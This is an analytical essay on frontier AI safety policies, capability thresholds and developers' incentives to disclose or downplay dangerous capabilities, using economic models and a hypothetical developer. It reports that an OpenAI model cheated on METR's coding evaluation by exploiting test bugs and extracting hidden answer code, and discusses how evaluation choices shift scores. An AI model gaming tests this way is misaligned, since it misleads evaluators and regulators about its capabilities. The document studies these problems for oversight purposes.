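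In their place, Anthropic committed to publishing two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly. For example, in February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

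One of Anthropic's easier goals to meet was launching ambitious research projects on information security. The company reported by April that it had launched them, and it then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

The second kind of document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the models' capabilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review a version with little or no redaction. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running trials.

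Anthropic has since revised the policy several times:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

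The thresholds therefore still exist, and their wording matters. The AI research threshold is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. This could mean doubling the progress in what AI systems can do or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specifies the first, which is probably harder to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy.

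A company can also reach a threshold without having a model that does. In November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had assessed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

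### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic says the old policy succeeded in some ways. It pushed the company to build better filters, its ASL-3 requirements proved manageable, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic also gives three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged.

The first is that models entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

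Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But governments have been slow to act, and policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

A single company may be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

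Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, planning to define them later. It says it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is the closest the post comes to discussing distorted incentives, and Anthropic doesn't say that its old policy gave it an incentive to underestimate what its models could do.

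Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to drop the old rule. By Anthropic's own account, it installed the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, so the rule still protected people in doubtful cases. Ambiguity did weaken Anthropic's ability to convince others. The third reason is stronger. Caution about a threshold is practical for a company when it means building better filters, but the same rule might require the company to stop if caution means building a defence that no company can build alone.

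### Did Anthropic withdraw a promise when it began to bind?

*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics argue that the pledge barely constrained Anthropic while its models were far from the thresholds, and that Anthropic withdrew it as they came close.

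The timing supports them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Version 3 replaced the policy. There were smaller precedents. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In 2024, after completing a set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing lowered the tests' quality.

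But the critics' argument is weaker for the research threshold than for the higher safety levels, where Anthropic itself says that it might be impossible to achieve the old safeguards alone. Crossing the research threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised similar reports for its most capable new models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

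Anthropic replies that it changed the policy openly and before reaching those levels. This addresses the charge that it broke its rules, but not the objection that the rules were supposed to hold even when inconvenient. A promise to stop is useful mainly because competitors and governments can rely on it, and they have less reason to do so if the company can rewrite the promise when it expects to have to keep it.

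In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI considers the Roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

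GovAI's preference is reasonable if the old promise was already unlikely to last. But the new policy also changes a developer's incentives when it tests for dangerous capabilities. Under version 3, a score of 63 would no longer automatically require a fixed and expensive set of safeguards, so Alder would have less reason to prefer a score of 41. It would also be under less pressure to install the safeguards once it knew the score was 63.

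### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All three companies' policies take competition into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

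Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework does allow this in principle, but a rival's release alone doesn't meet its conditions. In ordinary cases too, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind says that some safeguards are much less effective unless other developers of comparable models also adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether they do. This clause is broader than OpenAI's and has no comparable list of conditions.

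Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, the policy Anthropic adopted in February no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders can't easily judge a lead because competitors' best models may be unreleased.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful company can do little good by stopping if a careless one then supplies the same capability to the same customers. But the clauses can make each company's safeguards depend on those of its least careful rival. If OpenAI and another company each stay only slightly more protective than that rival, the standard for all of them may fall a long way without anyone breaking a rule.

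Under these clauses, one company's disclosures can also affect another's duties. Suppose a rival called Birch releases a model with weak safeguards and publishes evidence that the model has reached the High level in biology. If Alder has a clause like OpenAI's, it can use Birch's evidence to argue for weaker safeguards on Heron. If Birch hadn't published the evidence, Alder would have found it harder to confirm that the clause applied.

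### What the company has to publish

For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each of the three fields, and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above a High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may summarise or remove details to protect safety or its intellectual property.

That promise applies only to releases. If a finding is so serious that OpenAI decides not to release the model, the framework does not clearly require it to tell the public anything. OpenAI went further in its August 7 announcement about Astra, which concerned an unreleased model and a capability that OpenAI had not yet confirmed. The company said it made the disclosure because it believed in transparency with the public and with safety and security researchers.

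Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This may help regulators respond, but it may also leave the public uninformed.

Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can't avoid one by deciding that a model is below a threshold. It has also promised to address in these reports any gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. A more capable model is likely to widen these gaps and give Anthropic more to explain. But readers comparing reports have to check whether the thresholds have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to both the AI research threshold and the chemical and biological weapons threshold since the previous report.

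A worse finding can also lead Anthropic to publish less detail, because the company may redact text for public safety, commercial secrecy, privacy or legal reasons. In November, METR published a study of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons become stronger as the finding becomes more alarming.

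METR negotiated a partial remedy. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published alongside the study, explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

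## When does a developer gain by reporting less, and when by reporting more?

A developer whose model is above a threshold gains by disclosing this if the benefits of announcing the capability, plus the expected penalty for hiding it, exceed the cost of the resulting duties. Whether the developer wants to test the model at all depends on how the rule treats untested models. A simple numerical example of Alder's choices makes both points more precise. Alder's figures are all invented, so they show how the incentives work but not how large they are in real companies.

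### If Alder already knows that Heron is above the threshold

Alder's testers have found that Heron scores 63, above the threshold of 60, and nobody outside the company knows. If Alder reports the result, it gains B from the announcement, for example through new customers or a higher valuation. It also takes on duties that cost K in safeguards, delay and lost sales. If Alder hides the result, it avoids K, but there is a probability p that someone finds out. Alder then pays a fine F and suffers a loss of reputation R. It does better by reporting if

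B + p(F + R) > K.

Suppose the duties cost $50 million, the announcement is worth $20 million, the chance of discovery is 50% and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The condition becomes 20 + 0.5(1 + R) > 50, so R must be more than $59 million. The fine adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of hiding the result. If Alder reports, it does so mainly because it fears losing the trust of customers, investors and its own staff.

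A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, can change this. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine would be $600 million and the expected fine $300 million, so the company would report even if it had no reputation to lose. It would do so at any chance of discovery above 5%. Alder's turnover is only $2 billion, so its fine would be $60 million. That would make reporting and hiding equally attractive, and any potential loss of reputation would make reporting the better choice.

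| What changes | Loss of reputation needed before Alder reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing (B = 20, p = 0.5, F = 1, K = 50) | More than $59 million |
| The chance of discovery falls to 10% | More than $299 million |
| The announcement brings no benefit | More than $99 million |
| Alder also has to pay for the safeguards if someone finds out | More than $9 million |
| The fine rises to $60 million | Any loss at all |
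| The fine rises to $600 million | None |

The chance of discovery depends on who else can examine the model. If Alder publishes Heron's weights, anyone can repeat the biology test. If only Alder's staff use Heron, an employee would probably have to come forward.

The benefit of announcing may be smaller than it looks, because Alder can often get it without reporting the dangerous result. Most customers want a model that is good at science in general, so Alder can attract them by advertising Heron's chemistry and mathematics scores without mentioning virology.

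A developer can also gain by overstating a model's capability. If the duties cost only $15 million, Alder would report Heron's score of 63 without any threat of punishment, because the announcement is worth $20 million. But if Heron had scored only 55, Alder would also gain $5 million by falsely claiming that it had crossed the threshold.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, shows that a heavier penalty or a better chance of discovery can lead a seller to disclose less often, whereas the formula treats both as reasons to report. In his model, the seller has an estimate of what an asset is worth and owes the buyers damages if he is caught withholding it. One possible explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. Alder's fine would go to the government,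 so this effect may be weaker for AI developers. But a regulator that relies on a large fine to deter concealment might inspect silent companies less often, which would lower the chance of discovery.

Marinovic and Varas (2016) find in *No news is good news* that the risk of lawsuits for hiding bad news also leads firms to disclose less good news. If Alder faced a heavy penalty for hiding a dangerous capability, outsiders might take its silence as reassuring, which would give it less reason to publish the evidence behind a rule-out. Marinovic and Varas still argue that stricter laws may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

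### Should Alder test Heron at all?

Before anyone has tested Heron, Alder believes there is a probability q that it is above the threshold. A good test costs t. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the benefit of announcing and assume that Alder obeys the rule once it has a result.

If the duties begin only after a positive test, testing costs t + qK on average. With a $5 million test and a 30% chance that Heron is above the threshold, that is 5 + 0.3 × 50, or $20 million. Not testing costs Alder nothing unless Heron later does harm that Alder has to pay for. This rule makes testing less attractive for more dangerous models. If Alder were 95% sure that Heron was above the threshold, testing would cost $52.5 million on average.

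Liability for harm can make up the difference, but only if the possible damages are very large. Suppose a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of causing a disaster without the safeguards and no chance with them. For testing to be worth $20 million, the damages would have to be about $6.7 billion. Alder couldn't pay that. If it went bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its expected liability would be only $6 million, and it would still prefer not to test.

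The incentive reverses if the rule presumes that an untested model is above the threshold. Not testing now costs Alder the full $50 million. Testing costs t + qK, so it pays when

t < (1 − q)K.

If Alder had a 30% chance of being above the threshold, it would pay up to $35 million for a test. At 95%, it would pay at most $2.5 million, because it would almost certainly end up installing the safeguards anyway.

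This helps to explain precautionary classification. A cheap test is worth trying when a model is probably harmless. As models improve, cheap tests no longer settle whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found in biology, and testing becomes more expensive. Tests also become less likely to clear the model. At some point it is cheaper to install the safeguards without testing first. A developer may also classify a model cautiously because it is worried about harm, but the savings alone can be reason enough.

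This is a fairly good outcome for safety, since the safeguards are in place. But nobody learns how far above the threshold the model is, and Alder has no result to disclose. A rule can therefore lead developers to act as if a capability exists without measuring it.

The presumption also rewards developers for using a bad test. Suppose a test clears every harmless model but also half of the dangerous ones. If Heron has a 95% chance of being above the threshold, it would pass an accurate test only 5% of the time, but this one 52.5% of the time. Alder would then pay up to $26 million for the bad test and only $2.5 million for the accurate one. So the presumption gives a developer a reason to test, but someone else has to check that the test is accurate.

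### What a regulator can infer from silence

A regulator sometimes wouldn't need fines to make a developer report, because it could infer the worst from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six. The seller can't gain by being vague, so he states the true number.

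For AI developers the order is reversed, and those with the lowest scores publish first, because a regulator worries about high scores. Suppose four companies have models that score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a test of dangerous biology skills, and the regulator treats any silent company as having the average score of 50. The companies with 20 and 40 publish their results to avoid seeming more dangerous than they are. The regulator then assumes a score of 70, the average of the remaining two, so the company with 60 publishes too. The regulator can now infer that the only silent company scored 80. Economists call this process unravelling.

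*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result in a more general "persuasion game", with a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator as one example. The firm can withhold any of its data but can't falsify it. The regulator assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI regulators. Grossman limits it to statements that anyone can verify afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The statement "Heron scored 41 on these 100 questions with no tools" can be checked much like a diamond's weight. The claim that matters for a safety threshold, "Heron can't meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen", is closer to the doctor's.

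The regulator also has to know that the developer has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is informed.

A regulator can learn much less from a developer's silence when some developers don't test their models, because it can't tell those hiding a bad result from those that never tested. Suppose 100 developers each have a model with a 30% chance of being above the threshold. If all of them test, the 70 with good results publish them, and the regulator knows that the other 30 models are above the threshold. If only half of them test, 35 publish good results and 65 stay silent. Of these 65, 15 are hiding a bad result and 50 never tested. About 15 of the untested models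 are also above the threshold, so the chance that a silent developer's model is above it is 30 out of 65, or 46%.

A buyer who distrusts a seller can offer less money, but a regulator that distrusts a developer usually needs evidence or a legal presumption before imposing a duty. The EU's compute presumption partly solves this problem.

A developer that discloses a lot can still be selective. In a variation on his game, Milgrom assumes the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. If Alder runs 100 tests and describes ten of them in its system card, a careful reader should assume that the other 90 results are at least as worrying as the most worrying of the ten. But the reader can do this only if they know Alder ran 100 tests.

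Grossman's other solution is a warranty. Buyers who can't verify how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to guarantee it against breakdown looks as if he is hiding something. An AI developer could promise to pay for any harm its model does. This might work for frequent, moderate harms, but after a catastrophe the company could pay no more than its assets and insurance would cover.

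### When mandatory disclosure discourages testing

A legislator might respond by requiring developers to disclose whatever they find. This keeps developers from withholding results but can discourage them from testing in the first place. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call the effect paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

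When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller tests it and publishes the result to prove them wrong. When disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the law, buyers can infer that a silent seller didn't test, so a seller can avoid suspicion by not testing. In the example with 100 developers, a silent developer's model would then have a 30% chance of being above the threshold, the same as any untested model.

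Polinsky and Shavell (2012) describe a similar problem for product risks, which companies can learn about through research and testing. Disclosure requirements, and liability for breaking them, reduce the incentive to acquire this information because a company can no longer keep quiet about a bad result.

That option can be worth a lot to Alder. Suppose a published rule-out would be worth $10 million in customer confidence, the test costs $5 million, and Heron again has a 30% chance of being above the threshold. If Alder may keep a bad result secret at no risk, it has a 70% chance of gaining $10 million, so it expects to make $2 million by testing. If it has to disclose a bad result and take on $50 million of duties, it expects to lose $13 million by testing. Alder would therefore test under the voluntary rule and publish only a good result, but it would skip the test under the mandatory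 rule, leaving the public with no result at all.

Less testing isn't always bad for society. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that makes something more valuable from mere foreknowledge. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. A seller who pays for a test only to get a higher price may be wasting resources. But discouraging tests for dangerous capabilities is a real loss to society, because these tests let developers add safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

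Mandatory disclosure also works less well when sellers have private information before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* cites earlier research which found that it leads to the best outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not necessarily if the seller already knows more about the asset. AI developers usually do know more. Before the biology test, Alder has seen Heron's training data and early scores, and how its predecessor performed, so it can test thoroughly when it expects good news and test less when it doesn't.

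Requiring the test as well as the disclosure would stop Alder from claiming that it never ran the test. The laws in the second section do this in different ways for the largest developers. But if Alder also designs the test, it can choose how much the result reveals. *Test Design*, an economics paper on certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A regulator would learn from such a test only which side of the threshold Heron is on.

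### When investors and regulators hear the same claim

Alder wants the regulator to think Heron is weak, but it also wants investors to think Heron is strong. These temptations can sometimes cancel out, making an honest statement possible.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker whose claims can't be verified and carry no direct penalty. One example is a firm that wants to look profitable to get a high bond rating, but poor so that its union will accept low wages. Neither audience would believe the firm in private, but a public statement to both may be credible, because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other.

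The table shows how much Alder could gain, in millions of dollars, by telling the truth instead of lying.

| | Heron is strong | Heron is weak |
|---|---|---|
| With investors | +60 | −20 |
| With the regulator | −50 | +50 |
| With both, in public | +10 | +30 |

If investors believe that Heron is strong, Alder gains an extra $60 million if they are right but only $20 million if they are wrong, because customers soon notice a weak model. If the regulator believes that Heron is strong, its duties cost Alder $50 million either way. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker can be honest only if the truth earns at least as much as a lie in every case. The first two rows each contain a negative number, so neither investors nor the regulator can trust what Alder tells them in private. In public, both totals are positive, so Alder tells the truth.

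The result is fragile. If investors valued the news about a strong model at only $20 million, the figure used earlier for the benefit of announcing, the public total would be −30 and Alder would claim that Heron was weak. The offset also disappears if Alder can tell investors and the safety regulator different things. Investors care mostly about coding, mathematics and sales, while the regulator cares about pathogens and cyberattacks. Alder can therefore present Heron as impressive to investors while still presenting it as harmless to the regulator.

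Adding a second audience can also make a developer stop being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that the writer of a recommendation letter may be less honest if the subject will read it. Suppose a regulator offers confidential expert help, and Alder gains $5 million by telling it the truth, whatever the result. Suppose also that an alarming result, if made public, would frighten customers and cost Alder $20 million in lost business. Alder would then tell the regulator the truth in private, but would mislead both the regulator and its customers if it had to report publicly. This is an argument for the confidential reporting channels that Kolt and colleagues propose. Public reporting works better when the developer is tempted to lie to the two audiences in opposite directions.

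Laboratory evidence gives some support to the general idea. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the game experimentally and found clear evidence that adding an audience changed what speakers communicated. More information got through in games where the theory allows an honest outcome than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages. But the theory leaves out the reputational damage and legal penalties that a developer risks by misleading a regulator, so real developers may be more honest than it predicts.

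### Formal models of AI regulation

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model AI regulation and companies' decisions about when to release their systems. Four recent papers cover testing, safety standards, openness and release timing. None of them includes a developer that privately knows of a dangerous capability and could hide it, so none explains when a developer would do so.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) comes closest to modeling a developer's decision whether to test. In its model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system, and the side effects are more uncertain for more novel systems. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. It takes into account the harm it suffers from side effects, which is the same as any one household's, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

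As a result, the developer tests too rarely. In the paper's notation, u is the system's benefit to users, σ² is the expected harm to each person, and N is the number of households. The developer tests first only if σ² is greater than u, but society would want a test whenever σ² is greater than u/(N + 1). With 99 households and a benefit of 100, society would want a test once the expected harm per person passed 1, but the developer wouldn't test until it passed 100.

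Guerreiro and colleagues then compare several rules:

- Requiring approval before release isn't enough, because the developer still builds systems that are too risky.
- Mandatory testing without liability isn't enough either.
- Full liability for harm leads to the best outcome if the developer can pay any amount.
- If the developer can't pay more than its revenue, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, provided that testing is cheap.

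This supports the earlier point that liability alone may not persuade Alder to test. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the trial on a small group reveals the harm perfectly. In their model, the developer can't run a weak test or hide the result, and the trial would reveal even a harm that appears only when a rare attacker uses the system. They admit that working out how to measure such harms would be arduous. They also treat mandatory testing as a small burden because the trial takes up only a small part of a system's useful life. That is less convincing for frontier models, which competitors may overtake within months.

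A safety rule can backfire even when no company hides anything. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue, which increases with safety. If the regulator sets a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, the original developer can cut its safety spending because it knows the specialist will have to make up the shortfall.

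Suppose, using their basic formulas, that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the finished product has a safety level of 1. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. If the developer still adds 0.5, it earns 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75. If it adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9, and the developer makes a profit of 0.9 because it spends nothing. The developer therefore adds nothing, and the rule lowers safety from 1 to 0.9.

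Laufer and colleagues find that suitable safety standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. A duty that a capability threshold places on one company can therefore change how much another invests in safety. But in their model the regulator sees each product's safety level and punishes any shortfall, so a developer can't meet the standard just by reporting a higher level.

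Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, do include a threshold. A developer chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open), and pays a penalty if it is below the level that the regulator counts as open source. In some circumstances, its best choice is exactly the threshold level. A capability threshold could similarly draw developers to one side of it, a problem discussed in the later section on threshold design. Qiu and colleagues also find that the model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or raising the threshold changes the developer's behaviour more. They take that performance as given, so the regulator never has to rely on the developer to report it.

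In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask when a company should release a model that is good at finding software flaws. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers have an advantage because defenders need time to build, test and install repairs. Early access gives defenders a head start, and in the paper's simulations, a period of early access is best for both the defenders and the company, even after counting what the company loses by delaying the public release.

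The capability figures in these simulations come from a panel of language models, and the company has no private knowledge of its model's strength that it could conceal. Still, the result suggests a reason to report more that is missing from Alder's formula. A developer that wants defenders to prepare has to tell them before the release what its model can do.

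## How can a reported capability differ from the real one without anyone lying?

A developer can accurately report a score that is far from what its model can do, because every score depends on a series of judgements. Testers choose the tests, the version of the model and the criteria for success, and decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Someone must then decide what the results prove. More than one choice is usually defensible, so a developer that hopes for a low result can choose the option that favours that outcome each time without writing anything false.

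### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

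METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored such runs.

No law uses a time horizon as a threshold, but suppose that further safety duties began at 24 hours.

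| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result at a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Above |

Each rule has some merit. Counting the runs as failures makes sense because a run in which Sol copied the answer doesn't show that it can do the work. But the run doesn't show that Sol couldn't have done the work honestly, and under this rule a model that cheats more looks less capable. Leaving out the runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes probably exaggerates Sol's skill at software, though a regulator worried about hacking might want to know how good a model is at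 finding loopholes.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Both stated confidence intervals include 24 hours, so a regulator couldn't confidently place Sol on either side of the threshold even after choosing between the first two rules. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could alter the result without changing the scoring rule.

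METR has no model to sell, and it chose its usual rule before it saw Sol's results. If OpenAI had run the same test under a 24-hour threshold, it could truthfully have reported 11.3 hours "by the standard method".

### Choosing the tests

A developer's most basic choice is whether to test at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten reported biology and chemistry evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1.

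Even when a developer tests a capability, its choice of format can affect the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave to two of its models. When each question had one correct answer to pick, the newer model, o3, and the older one, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's progress because both models were already near the highest score it could usefully measure. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended version only after OpenAI's report. But a company that decides how closely to examine a new model by comparing it with the last one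 could have concluded from the first result that nothing had changed.

Two scores with the same test's name on them may not be comparable either. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, has 500 tasks. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay from May 2026 whose author also wrote OpenAI's post on the test's flaws, traces how companies ran it:

- Anthropic used 489 of the tasks for Claude 3.7 and all 500 for Claude 4.
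- It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's results over 5 trials, Opus 4.6's over 25, and Opus 4.7's over 5 again.
- OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards.

The essay offers an innocent explanation for such changes. The weeks before a launch can be chaotic. If a technical fault ruins some of the planned trials while everyone else is ready to release the model, the testers may report only the trials they have.

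METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228. Its estimates for the same models changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation.

A model can also look more capable than it is if its training data included the test's questions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as a reason for no longer reporting scores on that test. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues that exaggerated claims can arise without deliberate deception, because it is hard to know how good a model is.

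### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

Most of the examples so far might tempt a developer to report too little. When it talks to customers, it has the opposite temptation.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that connects it to the test and controls what it can see and remember. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

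With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. These differences affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The best run was also cheaper in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

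ARC Prize publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the features its developer built for it.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. Its earlier model, Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the official results, under a harness that made it work out each game afresh after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI already used these settings in its products.

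OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure. Many people then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. TNW made this mistake in its own launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI's argument is a good one, because a test that makes a model lose its plans tells customers little about the product they will use. But the argument applies equally to tests of hacking or biology, where a higher score could bring a developer more duties. A developer could advertise the result from its best harness and use a generic one for its dangerous-capability tests. Both results would be accurate, but the regulator would be assessing a weaker system than the one customers were buying. There is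 no sign that OpenAI did this with Astra, which it placed in its highest category for cyber risk. A sensible minimum is for developers to test for danger with the settings they recommend to paying customers.

### Which version of the model, and how much compute?

Developers keep changing a model until release and often afterwards. If Alder tests Heron three weeks before the end of training, it may get a biology score of 57 and conclude that the model is below the threshold, while the finished version would have scored 61 and crossed it. Testing the finished version would give a more accurate result but delay the launch.

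A safety buffer would help only if the dangerous ability appears well after the first warning signs. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that nobody can yet be sure it will.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. "Heron" could mean the plain model, the model with a search tool, a cheaper version that does less reasoning, or whichever update Alder's customers are using this month. Suppose Heron scores 55 at release and each monthly update adds two points. The third update takes it past the threshold of 60, but no single update looks like the substantial change that would require a new transparency report under the state laws.

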